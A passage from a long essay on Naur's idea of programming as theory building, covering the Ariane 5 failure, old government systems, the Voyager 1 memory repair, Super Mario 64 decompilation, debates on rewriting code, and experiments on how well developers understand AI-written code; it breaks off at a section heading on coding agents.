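A simpler reading of the accident is that the project needed a better test, and nobody's theory of the software was at issue. Engineers could have put the unit on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and fed it artificial acceleration signals that matched the predicted flight. The board said this would have exposed the fault. After the accident, simulations with the actual flight path reproduced the failure. A tester could have run such simulations without knowing what the horizontal bias was.

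The project had a second opportunity in its simulations of complete flights. It originally planned to include the real units, but in 1992 it decided to represent them with software models. The project argued that the test facility could not produce signals precise enough for the navigation software, and that the facility's simulation ran in 6-millisecond steps while the unit worked in 1-millisecond steps. It also argued that engineers could imitate a failing unit only with a model, and that earlier tests had fully qualified the units. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project should have given up some precision to test the whole system together.

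The last of those reasons was the most damaging. The people who tested the whole system relied on the earlier tests of the unit, and the people who ran those tests worked from a specification that left out Ariane 5's flight path. Each group could believe that the other had accounted for that path.

I think the simpler reading of this accident is largely right. It is also more useful, because a rule that every unit must pass a test with the real flight path is much easier to follow than one that somebody must remember what every part of the software assumes. It would also have worked to stop the alignment at lift-off, or to let the unit keep sending its best estimates after an error. The designers had followed a policy suited to random hardware faults, for which a second unit is a sensible backup, but a second unit with the same software does not protect against a mistake in that software.

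Naur's account helps to explain why the test was missing. Someone has to decide which facts about the world are relevant to a test before it is run, and the partners had decided that the flight path was not. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) places the real causes in system engineering, the work of making the parts of a system fit together, and disputes the diagnosis of poor software engineering that it finds in the board's report. On that view, the theory that mattered covered the whole rocket, and it was divided among several companies.

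Most of the board's remedies involve written records and tests. The board wanted specifications to include flight paths, and the documents that justify design decisions to get the same attention as code. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, includes a review of all flight software to identify the implicit assumptions in the code and its justification documents. The board also thought the makers of every critical device should have to declare its limits. If the unit's specification had stated the horizontal speed up to which the alignment software worked, an engineer would have needed only minutes to compare that figure with the predicted flight.

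Somebody would first have had to calculate the figure, but the designers had already listed the variables at risk, and there were only seven. Naur's argument that no written list can cover the next case is weaker for assumptions of this kind, because a programmer can go through a program's numbers one by one and ask how large each may become. There is no comparable procedure for discovering what the library's designers meant by a branch.

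One recommendation does depend on people who understand the design. The board asked for reviewers from outside the project and wanted reviews to consider "the substance of arguments" rather than check that someone had done a verification.

### Old systems in government

The requirement that kept Ariane's alignment function running was more than ten years old in 1996. Governments depend on programs several times that age. Of the 11 US federal systems that GAO judged most in need of modernisation in 2025, the oldest, at the Department of Defense, was 60 years old. Eight of the 11 used outdated programming languages, four had hardware or software that was no longer fully supported, and seven had known security weaknesses. The Treasury's two systems, aged 59 and 51, used COBOL and assembly language, a notation close to a particular machine's own instructions.

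Replacing such systems is slow. GAO had named an earlier group of ten in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three. The ten had cost about $337 million a year in total to operate and maintain. The trade publication FedScoop reports that the seven still waiting cost hundreds of millions a year. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records system. It abandoned the first three attempts because of poor planning, high costs and the time they took. Users at the first five sites to receive the system from the fourth attempt were still generally dissatisfied in 2025.

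The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is also short of staff who know old technology, which GAO found to be one of several difficulties with its ageing air traffic control systems. The FAA had rated 105 of its 138 systems unsustainable or potentially unsustainable.

The audits don't count the people who know why a particular system works as it does, and that number can be high or low whatever the supply of COBOL programmers. The Environmental Protection Agency's system on the 2025 list is 51 years old but uses no outdated language, so the agency could hire someone who reads its code easily and still have nobody who can explain why it was written that way. A COBOL system whose maintainers have always trained their successors might have the opposite problem, with a few people who know it thoroughly and hardly any applicants to join them.

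Mockus's figures suggest that knowledge of a particular system can be scarce even where everyone knows the programming language. The followers at Avaya evidently knew the languages, since they changed the same files as their mentors, but they made less than half as many changes. Some of that gap comes from how Mockus chose the mentors, but a shortage of programmers who knew the languages cannot explain it.

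An agency can reduce its need for COBOL programmers by translating the code into a newer language, by hand or with AI, but this does not recover the forgotten reasons for how the code works. A faithful translation of a tax program will treat every case as the old one did, even where nobody can now justify the treatment. To decide whether to keep that treatment, the agency needs someone who knows the tax rules and the program's history.

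GAO expects a modernisation plan to contain milestones, a description of the work, and an account of what will happen to the old system. Only three of the 11 systems had a plan with all of these elements. An agency can include all three without finding out who still understands the old system, or having those people spend time with the team that will replace it.

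## Can a dead program be revived from its text and documents?

If an agency waits until the last of the people who understand a program has retired, it has only the program and its documents to work from. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur called revival "strictly impossible", by which he meant only re-establishing a program's theory "merely from the documentation". His warnings about the cost of revival apply to a broader sense of the word, in which a new team builds whatever theory it can.

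Hardly any evidence could count against the narrow claim. Testing whether a new team had recovered the original theory would require comparing its answers with the original team's, and once a program is dead, nobody can give the original team's answers. Researchers could keep a new team away from an original team that is still available and compare their answers later, but the studies of departures and handovers did not do this.

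The program's owner needs a team that can change the program safely, which rarely requires the original theory. A safe change adds what someone asked for, keeps everything users rely on, and doesn't make the next change harder. The repair of a spacecraft and the reconstruction of a video game show how much of this a new team can learn to do.

### Repairing Voyager 1

NASA's space probe Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is farther from Earth than anything else people have made. On 14 November 2023 it stopped sending readable data, though it still received commands. One of its three computers, the flight data subsystem, packages measurements for the radio to send. NASA (2024) found that about 3 percent of this computer's memory was corrupted and that one chip holding part of the program had stopped working.

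The engineers could not repair the chip, so they decided to store the affected code elsewhere in the same memory. No single place had room for all of it, so they divided the code into sections, put these in different places and adjusted them to keep working as a whole. They also had to update every reference to the code from other parts of the memory. Suppose an instruction sends the computer to location 700, which is on the dead chip. If the engineers move the code from 700 to 1900, they have to find and change every instruction that refers to 700. If they miss one, the computer will try to run whatever the dead chip returns.

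The team sent the code for engineering data to its new location on 18 April 2024. A signal takes about 22.5 hours each way, so the team learned on 20 April that the change had worked. Further commands on 17 May brought back science data from two instruments, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Team Accomplishes Tricky Thruster Swap*. Popular Science's *Voyager 1 defies the odds yet again and is back online* reports that NASA announced on 13 June that all the operating instruments were returning usable data.

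NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer*, published while the cause was still unknown, described a difficulty that Naur would have recognised. The engineers often had to consult decades-old documents whose writers had not anticipated the present problems, and they needed time to work out what else a new command might do. The documents were also incomplete. During an earlier fault, project manager Suzanne Dodd told Business Insider that there had been no big push to create a project library and that retiring engineers took their boxes home to their garages.

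People who knew the system were harder to find than documents. In *Termination Shock*, a magazine article based on interviews with the team, Roeder (2024) describes a staff of about a dozen, many of them part-time. None was a flight-software engineer, and nobody remembered the details of the code. Larry Zottarelli, the last original engineer still working on the project, had retired in 2016 at 80, according to TechRadar's *The people that built the spacecraft are not alive anymore*. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the mission, therefore brought in specialists from its other projects and at least two retirees, one of whom had started on Voyager before the launch.

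In Naur's terms, the program was only partly dead. JPL's main loss was the theory of one computer's software. Dodd had first worked on Voyager in 1984, and the project's chief scientist had joined in 1977, so people who understood the mission and the spacecraft as a whole were still there.

The archive supplied much of what was missing. Early in March the team wrote directly to the computer's memory, bypassing its software. Earlier engineers had avoided doing this since launch, and their memos showed how much they feared it. The reply looked like noise until somebody noticed that the value 333B kept recurring. Engineers had given up on the computer's backup memory in 1981. The last value they wrote to every location was 3333, and a stuck bit in each word turned this into 333B. The apparent noise was therefore a copy of the computer's memory. The team compared it with a copy saved before the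 fault and found that 256 words were wrong, the number that one failed chip would affect. The engineer who spotted the pattern may have remembered the events of 1981 or read about them. Either way, nobody in 1981 had reason to expect that the leftover value would later help identify a fault.

Two software engineers then worked out where to put the code. Armen Arslanian, 28, came from a project to visit an asteroid, and Dave Cummings, 70, came from one to bring back samples from Mars. They pinned hand-drawn circuit diagrams from the archive to a wall and annotated them with sticky notes. Jeff Mellstrom, who led the repair, said in EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft* that the programming language was documented, but no development tools, test hardware or emulator (a program that imitates the old computer) remained. The team could check the new code only by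 reading it.

The change worked anyway, which is good evidence that a team can learn what a program does from its text and documents with some help from people who know its surroundings. It is harder to say how much help the repair required, because nobody has separated what the team got from the retirees from what it got from the archive. Dodd doubts that written records are enough. She told Roeder that however hard people try to write things down, "you can't capture everything that you've learnt".

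But the repair required less of the team than the kind of revival Naur had in mind. The relocated code did the same job as before, so the engineers had to preserve the data format but didn't need to know why somebody had chosen it in the 1970s. Naur's group B, which struggled only with extensions, might have managed such a repair too.

### Source code without its authors

The volunteers who reconstructed the source code of *Super Mario 64*, a Nintendo 64 game, had no project team to join. They started from the game as Nintendo sold it, which contains the processor instructions that a compiler produced from the source code, but not the source code itself. Turning such instructions back into source code is called decompilation.

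The volunteers used a strict form of it, called matching decompilation. A wiki definition quoted in Read Only Memo says the new source code must compile to exactly the same binary as the original, usually with the same compiler. A volunteer studies the machine instructions for one function, writes source code that seems to do the same, compiles it and compares the bytes. If any byte differs, the volunteer tries another version.

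Anyone can make the comparison for the finished game by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that two different files almost never share by accident. The *Super Mario 64* project publishes hashes for the Japanese, American and European versions. Santilli, a programmer who tried the project's instructions, confirmed that the source produced the original game byte for byte. In *How Ocarina of Time was decompiled*, a talk about another Nintendo game, Engler (2021) says that matching is harder than ordinary decompilation but makes testing for equivalence trivial.

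A rebuilt file identical to the original gives more assurance than most maintainers ever get from testing. A test covers only the cases somebody thought of, but two identical files will behave identically in every case on the same machine, faults included, so the volunteers don't have to worry that they misread a rare branch of the code. As long as they only rename things and tidy up, they can repeat the comparison to check that they have changed nothing.

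However, matching bytes say nothing about what the program's parts are for. Imagine that someone decompiles the library program. These two lines could compile to the same bytes, provided that the names in the second stand for the same things as the names and numbers in the first:

```
if (f27(p) >= 10) return 0;
if (books_on_loan(borrower) >= LOAN_LIMIT) return REFUSED;
```

A reader of the second line knows what the library is doing. The compiler ignores the difference in names because the finished program doesn't need them. A program can be fully decompiled before all its parts are named and documented. The *Super Mario 64* project describes its decompilation of the three versions as full, but complete naming and documentation as still in progress. The oldest files in one copy of the project date from August 2019, and this description was still there at least six months later.

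A reader can recover the names of things in a program more easily than the designers' intentions. Suppose the number 28 appears in three places in the library program, as the length of a loan in days, the number of days before the library writes off a missing book, and the number of characters that fit on a label. A careful reader can tell these apart by following what the program does with each. But if the library shortens its loans to 21 days, the reader can't tell whether it should also write off missing books after 21 days. The designers may have meant to give borrowers one more loan period to find the book, or they may have simply picked four weeks, and the program's bytes would be the same either way. The bytes also contain no trace of designs that the designers tried and dropped.

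Matching source code may even be difficult to change. If a volunteer has copied a memory address into it as a plain number, the bytes will match, but a single new instruction can move whatever was at that address. The volunteers then have to find every reference to what has moved, as Voyager's engineers did. Once they change what the program does, the hash is no longer useful, because it won't match whether the change is good or bad.

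Later work on the code is therefore more informative than the match. *Super Mario 64 Port*, a project that builds on the decompiled source, can produce versions that run directly on Linux and Windows. Its programmers had to separate the game from the parts of the code that were specific to the console, such as those for drawing pictures and reading the controller. They had acquired enough of a theory to make a substantial change that Nintendo's programmers had not prepared for.

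Still, a port is a favourable case, since everyone agrees that the game should play as it did before. It does not show whether the new programmers would extend the design as the old ones would have, or better. A new team's theory need not be worse than the original. Engler lists finding glitches, which players exploit to finish as fast as possible, among the reasons for decompiling a game. The original programmers usually did not foresee these glitches, so a volunteer who can explain one knows something about the program that they may never have known.

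### Should a new team start afresh?

Naur's advice to discard the old text would have been pointless for *Super Mario 64*, since rewriting the program from scratch would produce a different game. The advice suits a program whose owner wants some work done and does not mind how the program does it.

Joel Spolsky, a founder of Fog Creek Software, made the best-known argument against rewriting in *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (Joel on Software, 2000). He and Naur agreed that understanding someone else's code is harder than writing new code. Naur concluded that a new team should write its own, but Spolsky thought programmers who call old code a mess are usually wrong, because they have not done the hard work of reading it. His example is a two-page function that only displays a window but has accumulated additions that nobody can explain. He says these are bug fixes, including one for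 computers without Internet Explorer and another for users who pull out a floppy disk while the program is reading it. Each bug took weeks of real use to find, even if the fix is a single line, and a team that starts again throws all these fixes away.

Spolsky added that a company planning a rewrite probably no longer has the team that wrote the first version, so it cannot count on that team's experience. Naur's new team also lacks the original programmers' experience, and has even less idea which faults to expect.

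This is a serious objection to Naur, because he says a program's theory includes how the program fits the world. If the people who learned about the floppy disks have gone, the odd line of code may be the only evidence of what they learned. But Spolsky's examples now show that it is poor evidence. Hardly anyone uses floppy disks any more, and he also mentions an ugly call that keeps a program working on old versions of Windows 95. That call could be deleted today, but a maintainer who didn't know the reason for it would have to keep it or take a risk.

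Spolsky's main case was Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers. Netscape rewrote its browser from scratch and had no major release for almost three years. Its market share collapsed during that time, though Microsoft was also supplying a competing browser with Windows. Spolsky was judging from outside the company, just as the new version reached its first public test. The rewrite was a disaster for Netscape's business, but Netscape had made the new code open source, and the successful Firefox browser grew out of it a few years later.

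Spolsky also described Pyramid, Microsoft's attempt to rewrite its word processor, Word. Microsoft gave up on the rewrite, but it had kept working on the old code and so still had a product to sell. Anyone following Naur's advice might at least take the same precaution.

Other programmers have disputed Spolsky's rule from experience. Lane (2010) rejected it in *Code Re-engineering* after a career in which employers often gave him bad code to re-engineer. The Slashdot post *When Rewriting an App Actually Makes Sense*, by vlangber, presented one company's account of rewriting its whole application. Like Spolsky's, this testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer.

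More cases of this kind would not settle the question. A company that rewrites its program never finds out what would have happened if it had kept the old one. Companies may also be more likely to rewrite unusually bad code, which would make rewriting look worse than it is. Those that fail quietly seldom publish an account, which would make rewriting look better than it is. Most importantly for Naur's argument, success in these stories means sales or a finished product. To test his advice, researchers would have to give the same dead program to several similar teams, tell half to keep the text and half to start afresh, and follow both groups through years of changes.

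Spolsky preferred gradual repair. In Joel on Software's *Rub a dub dub* (2002), he describes spending three weeks cleaning up his own company's bug-tracking program through small, logical transformations. The program worked the whole time, and when he came across something odd, usually an old bug fix, he could leave it intact. Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, calls Spolsky's advice mostly good and says that Linux kernel developers also tend to evolve old code into new. But neither example is a revival, because Spolsky was repairing code he had written himself and Linux has never lost all its developers.

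A new team can also write a fresh program and keep the old one for comparison. Suppose the library's new programmers feed the same loans into both versions, and only the new one charges a fine for books due on 27 December. The difference leads them to ask a librarian about a rule they had not known existed, and they learn that the branches close between Christmas and New Year. This approach preserves much of what Spolsky wanted to save, without asking anyone to build a theory around somebody else's text. However, it takes more work than simply starting again, and it finds only the differences that the chosen loans reveal.

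### When revival has worked

The Voyager engineers and the game's volunteers succeeded with advantages that many owners of old programs lack, including the ability to observe what the program did. In Scientific American's *Voyager 1's Immortal Interstellar Requiem*, Dodd said this fault was worse than earlier ones because the team could not see the memory. Once the team could see it, they found the damage within weeks. The volunteers could compare every byte, and researchers who rebuild part of a neural network from its description can likewise compare outputs. Naur wrote about reviving a program from its documentation, but a team that can watch the program run also has a source of knowledge that cannot be out of date.

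The programs' purposes also stayed the same. Voyager 1 still had to send its measurements, and the game still had to play the same way, so the old behaviour was still correct. The library program's old behaviour can't settle what it should do when the library starts lending to schools. A tax program is in between, because most of last year's rules still apply, but the new team has to know which ones a new law was meant to replace.

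The people in these cases wanted to do the work. Arslanian agreed to join the Voyager effort because the mission was historic. After news of the fault spread, relatives of former Voyager staff offered to send boxes of papers from their garages. Engler lists fun and challenge among the reasons for decompiling a game. Newcomers who take over abandoned open-source projects also choose their projects, though many of those projects still had someone who could help. An accounting system attracts few volunteers, so its owner would have to pay people to study it for months before they changed anything.

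The time needed to revive a program depends heavily on its size. Voyager's flight data subsystem has only 16 kilobytes of memory, less than the plain text of Roeder's article, yet a team of specialists took seven months to restore it. For larger programs, the last part of the work can be the slowest. A group called tangOS decomps reports that it has decompiled about 98 percent of the functions in *Super Mario 64 DS*, a version for a later console, but only about 91 percent of the code's bytes. The remaining functions must therefore be about five times as long, on average, as the finished ones. Coding agents may shorten such work, but without them, a tax agency that has to apply a new law by January is unlikely to have time for a new team to read through a program many times larger than Voyager's.

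## Do developers understand code that an AI wrote for them?

A team that inherits an old program usually knows that it doesn't understand the program. Developers who have an AI write their code may not understand a program they have just finished either, because it can run and pass its tests without anyone having built a theory of it. The experiments so far suggest that developers understand AI-written code less well than code they wrote themselves, but better than code they have never seen. Much seems to depend on how they use the AI.

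### Three kinds of debt

Programmers have long used the term "technical debt" for the extra work that results when a team saves time by writing messy code and each later change takes longer. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds two more debts. Cognitive debt is the erosion over time of a team's shared understanding of its software, and Storey identifies that understanding with Naur's theory. Intent debt is a lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons. Technical debt is in the code, cognitive debt is in people, and intent debt is in documents and other records, such as tests.

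Suppose a coding agent adds the school loans to the library program by entering the school as a borrower and scattering the necessary exceptions through the code. Those exceptions are technical debt. The team also has cognitive debt if none of the programmers knows that the program treats the school as a borrower, or what else depends on this. It has intent debt if nobody has recorded that the library wants its stock counts to include books held at schools. A team can have one of these without the others. For example, an agent can write tidy code that nobody on the team has read. Messy code does less harm while its author is around and remembers every exception.

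Storey expects the debts to make one another worse. Newcomers who find no record of a program's purpose can't form an accurate picture of it, and people without one make poor changes, which leave the code harder to understand. She thinks AI may reduce technical debt, since it can tidy code and write tests. But it also produces code faster than a team can understand it, so the other two debts may grow.

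Storey's main example is a student team on an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey went through the problem with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. The case illustrates Naur's argument well, but it is weak evidence about AI because student teams also got stuck before AI could write code, and Storey does not compare this team with one that wrote its code by hand.

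"Erosion" is also an odd word to use when nobody ever understood the code. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026), a review that Storey co-wrote, defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a person or team understands and what they need to understand for their present or future work. This definition covers both a team that has forgotten its design and a developer who accepted generated code without reading it.

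Others apply the term to individuals. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, use it to mean that one person understands a program too little for a particular task. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, had AI build whole features without reviewing the code, and found himself lost in his own projects and less and less able to decide confidently what to do next. Some researchers use the term for a decline in people's abilities or mental effort, as in a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. That problem is different from Naur's, because even an excellent programmer has no theory of a program she has never opened.

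### An experiment with planted faults

Oertel and colleagues tested how well people understand code they have just produced with a chatbot. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers, among others, all with at least basic Java programming skills. Each received three small problems: removing the line break at the end of a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. They solved one without AI, solved another with the chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied the order and which problem went with which condition. They accepted a solution only once it passed their tests.

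The researchers did not tell participants that a test of understanding would follow, because participants might then have studied their code unusually closely. The researchers planted four faults in each solution a participant had produced, and five in a ready-made solution to the problem the participant had only read about. The faults were small changes to the logic. In the library program, a similar fault would be refusing a loan to people with more than ten books instead of ten or more, which would let everyone borrow an eleventh. Participants then had to find the faults without AI or other help.

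| | Self-written code | Generated code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found, adjusted | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Marks that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

According to the paper's summary, participants handled self-written code 20 percent faster than generated code and found 11 percent more faults in it. Both figures compare plain averages from the first two rows of the table, and the researchers did not test either difference separately. The 11 percent is about a third of a fault per person: participants found an average of 3.5 of the four faults in their own code and 3.2 in the generated code.

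The researchers tested the time participants took per fault found, after allowing for the problem, the order and the participants' experience. Participants were 21.7 percent faster with their own code than with generated code. This difference is barely significant (*p* = 0.043, where the usual limit is 0.05), and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 38 percent. The evidence is much stronger that participants were faster with generated code than with unseen code, needing 52 percent less time per fault (*p* < 0.001). So they knew more about the chatbot's code than a stranger would. They had at least worked on the problem, written prompts and judged the answers.

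Participants also produced solutions significantly faster with the chatbot, taking 14 and a half minutes on average instead of almost 25. They then spent half a minute longer looking for faults in the generated code than in their own. At that rate, a developer could return to the code about 20 times before losing the time saved, but this estimate is too high because participants missed 20 percent of the faults in generated code and 11.5 percent in their own, and a missed fault can waste far more than half a minute.

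The researchers measured participants' reliance on the chatbot as the share of lines in a solution that came from it, and lack of engagement as the share of words in the prompts that were copied from the problem description. Both were associated with significantly slower fault finding, and the combination was worse than the two separate effects would suggest (*p* = 0.002). The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it cannot show what caused the difference. Someone who was tired or bored may have pasted in the description and also looked for faults carelessly. The results may also have depended on the problem. In ten trials before the experiment, the chatbot never solved the grade problem at the first attempt from the description alone, so participants who had to use the chatbot for that problem probably had to do more of the thinking.

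About half the participants rated their understanding of their own code and the generated code equally, while 12 of 33 rated their understanding of their own code higher and three rated their understanding of the generated code higher. People with higher ratings also tended to find faults faster, so participants had some awareness of their cognitive debt, at least when asked. But they did not use the time they had saved to check the generated code more thoroughly. Ten said they had checked it only superficially, and one of them described this as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Participants ran the tests about as often in both conditions.

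Each problem required only a single method, a short block of code that does one job. A program of that size has hardly any design, so the experiment could not show whether people can distinguish a change that fits the design from a patch. Finding a planted fault also depends partly on memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59 percent of the faults they found in their own solutions, but only 34 percent of those they found in the generated ones. They had written their own solutions very recently, and developers forget their own code, so the difference might be smaller after a few months.

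The chatbot used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that ran on the researchers' own hardware with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A stronger model would need less correction, so developers might understand its code even less. But it might also write code closer to what they expect, which would be easier to follow. The results also don't cover coding agents.

### Why other experiments gave different results

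Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 people learning Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. All of them wrote Python every week, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks, and half could use a chatbot that would write complete solutions if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 standard deviations, *p* = 0.01). The chatbot did not save a significant amount of time.

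The gap was largest for questions about finding errors. People without the chatbot had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them on their own. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants similarly said they later knew where to look for faults because of the mistakes they had made while programming.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the chatbot's users into six groups:

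| How they used the chatbot | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

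People without the chatbot averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, so those who asked it about concepts or wanted explanations learned about as much. The people who had the chatbot fix their code spent the most time and learned the least. What people ask an AI therefore seems to matter more than how long they work with it. But the groups are tiny, and the people who asked for explanations may already have been more curious.

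The quiz covered Trio, not the programs people had just written, so it did not test anyone's theory of a program. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Naur's subject by asking 54 students about their own code. The students built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half had a coding agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent produced more accurate programs in less time, but did much worse on questions about them (by more than 0.8 standard deviations, *p* < 0.002).

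The agent's users did worse when they had to recall names from their code, recognise pieces of it, or say what a piece was for. But there was no clear difference when they had to predict how the website would behave if a piece changed. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy. If they were not, the agent's users had lost more of their memory of the code than of their ability to reason about it.

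The students then had to extend their programs, for example by adding a new way to win and a reset button. This time everyone had only the restricted chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. Students who had used the agent started with better programs but understood them less, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Among students whose first programs were equally accurate, those who had used the agent tended to do worse.

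Students who approved the agent's changes file by file answered 78 percent of the questions correctly, and those who let changes through without reviewing them answered 62 percent. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the average of the students who had to write their own code. The six who asked the agent to explain the code scored 64 percent, no better than those who pasted in the task's requirements. That finding seems to conflict with Shen and Tamkin's result, but people may ask for an explanation because they already don't understand the code.

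Two smaller studies found less difference. According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, Qiao and colleagues gave 15 people tasks in an existing codebase and found that the AI tool GitHub Copilot improved their performance but not their comprehension. This doesn't show that Copilot harmed comprehension. Other people have already written most of the code in an existing codebase, so a developer who uses AI there gives up less of the understanding that comes from writing. Participants who frequently checked the AI's work also tended to understand the code better.

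In a study of 21 people, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between those with and without AI. But developers who let the AI steer them did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain what they had done or apply it elsewhere. Tavantzis and colleagues emphasise the second finding in their summary, while Oertel and colleagues report both. The two findings are compatible if other developers used AI and learned as much as they would have without it. The study may also have been too small to detect an average difference. If it compared two groups of 10 or 11 people, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found.

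The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things and partly because people in the same condition used AI in very different ways. Balepur and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that the way of working matters, because they randomly chose which students had to write code themselves. In the other studies, participants chose how to use the AI, so we can't tell whether a developer who usually pastes in requirements would learn more if an employer made her ask questions.

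### What developers report

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026, mostly articles by people who work in software. Writers describe developers who cannot explain code they have added to a program, and engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust. One says a repair that takes ten minutes when someone understands the system can take four hours when nobody does. Others say reviewers, faced with so much generated code, check whether it works instead of discussing it with its author.

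In the 2000s, most of Microsoft's developers got answers about code by asking the colleague who added it. That doesn't help if the colleague accepted the code from an AI without understanding it. There may not even be a forgotten reason to recover, because no person chose between the alternatives.

The review cannot show how common any of this is. The reviewers deliberately gave no counts, and people who have had trouble may be more likely to write about it. The sources are also not fully independent. The largest number appeared in March 2026, the month after a blog post by Storey spread the term "cognitive debt", and the reviewers note that many of the accounts are responses to her post.

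The writers propose many remedies. Some would require developers to explain each change before adding it to the program, and one describes an agent that quizzes the developer and blocks the change until they can explain it. Others would limit each change to what a person can review in one sitting, record the reasons for it, or have two developers retype and discuss a difficult piece of generated code. The experiments make these remedies plausible, but the review contains no test of whether they work on real projects.

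Other developers say they have learned new skills with AI. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, respondents also said they had written down tacit knowledge as instructions and standards for AI to follow. The survey asked what AI let them do that they could not do before, which encouraged positive answers. Still, AI may give developers a better reason to keep records, because an agent may use a note about a design decision on the day someone writes it. A team's intent debt could therefore shrink even while its cognitive debt grows.

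Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading, research, and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose. They still needed to ask about the project's conventions, business rules and architecture, which are much closer to a program's theory. If they do ask those questions, AI may be replacing the conversations that mattered least to Naur.

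### How much understanding is enough?

Developers have always relied on libraries they haven't read, and Storey agrees that no one person has ever needed to understand a whole system. Some who disagree with her go further and say that developers often don't need to understand the system at all, just as managers have always had to trust their teams. Willison's example of code that hardly needs attention is code that fetches data from a database and outputs it in a standard format. A developer can try it out, guess how it works and glance at the code to make sure. He worries more about the core of an application, where developers who can't follow the code also can't plan new features confidently.

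Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, treats a team's lack of understanding of its program as a debt. The team can take longer over each change, which is like paying interest, or spend time learning the program, which is like paying down the debt. The better choice depends on how much time each would take. On this view, it would be wasteful to study code that nobody will ever need to change.

The experiments give this reply some support. Balepur and colleagues' students extended their programs about equally well despite the difference in understanding, and the participants who looked for planted faults lost much less time than the chatbot had saved them. But the comparison with managers and libraries is incomplete, because a manager can ask the team and a library usually has maintainers who understand it, while there may be no person who understands a piece of generated code. Whether the agent that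 wrote the code can take that person's place is a separate question. Willison also quotes Geoffrey Litt, who argues that developers need to understand a program to help decide what it should become. For example, someone who doesn't know that the library program has a concept of a branch will not suggest entering the school as one.

It is also hard to say how much understanding is enough before the next request is known. Tavantzis and colleagues' definition of cognitive debt includes the understanding that future work requires, so people can say afterwards that any team in trouble had cognitive debt and any team without trouble had none. A fair test would have to measure understanding before the requests arrive.

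Researchers could have several dozen teams build similar programs with coding agents over six months, and require half of them, chosen at random, to explain every change before accepting it. They would then ask all the teams why the main parts of their programs are as they are, and then give them all the same unexpected requests. Some requests would affect only one part of the program, while others would cut across its design, as the library's request for a stock count did. The teams would keep their agents throughout, as they would at work, and the requests would continue for several rounds, because a change that fits the design badly often causes trouble only later.

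If teams that could not explain their programs handled these requests as reliably as the others and with no more effort, developers would need much less of a theory than Naur thought. If these teams needed more effort with each round, especially for requests that affected many parts of the design, Storey's concern would be justified. The researchers could also give some of the struggling teams a written record of the reasons behind their programs. A quick recovery would suggest that intent debt was the main problem, while continued trouble would suggest that the teams lacked an understanding they could not get by reading.

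## Can a coding agent build and keep a theory of a program?

Current coding agents can build something that works like a theory of part of a program, but they lose it when the session ends. If nobody on a team can explain a piece of generated code, the team can still ask an agent about it. The answer may be good, but even the agent that wrote the code usually has to work it out again. In experiments, the notes that developers write for agents have made little difference to how often the agents succeed.

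*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) uses a small research agent to explain how coding agents work. Before each call to the language model, the agent's software combines standing instructions, the task, and a record of the tools it has run and their results into one text. The model replies with an action, such as running a test, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the record. The record starts empty with each new task, and the model itself does not change.

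An agent that opens a repository is therefore in much the same position as a team that inherits a program after its authors have left, and it starts from that position again in every session. The agent does read faster than any team, and it knows a lot about programming from its training. Many agents also keep notes. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven systems' source code, describes agents that load files of project instructions and others that save a transcript of each session. A transcript can include failed attempts that a human team would never write down. But in a later session, the agent still has to find the relevant part and see why it matters, as group B had to do with group A's documentation.

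### Three views of what agents can hold

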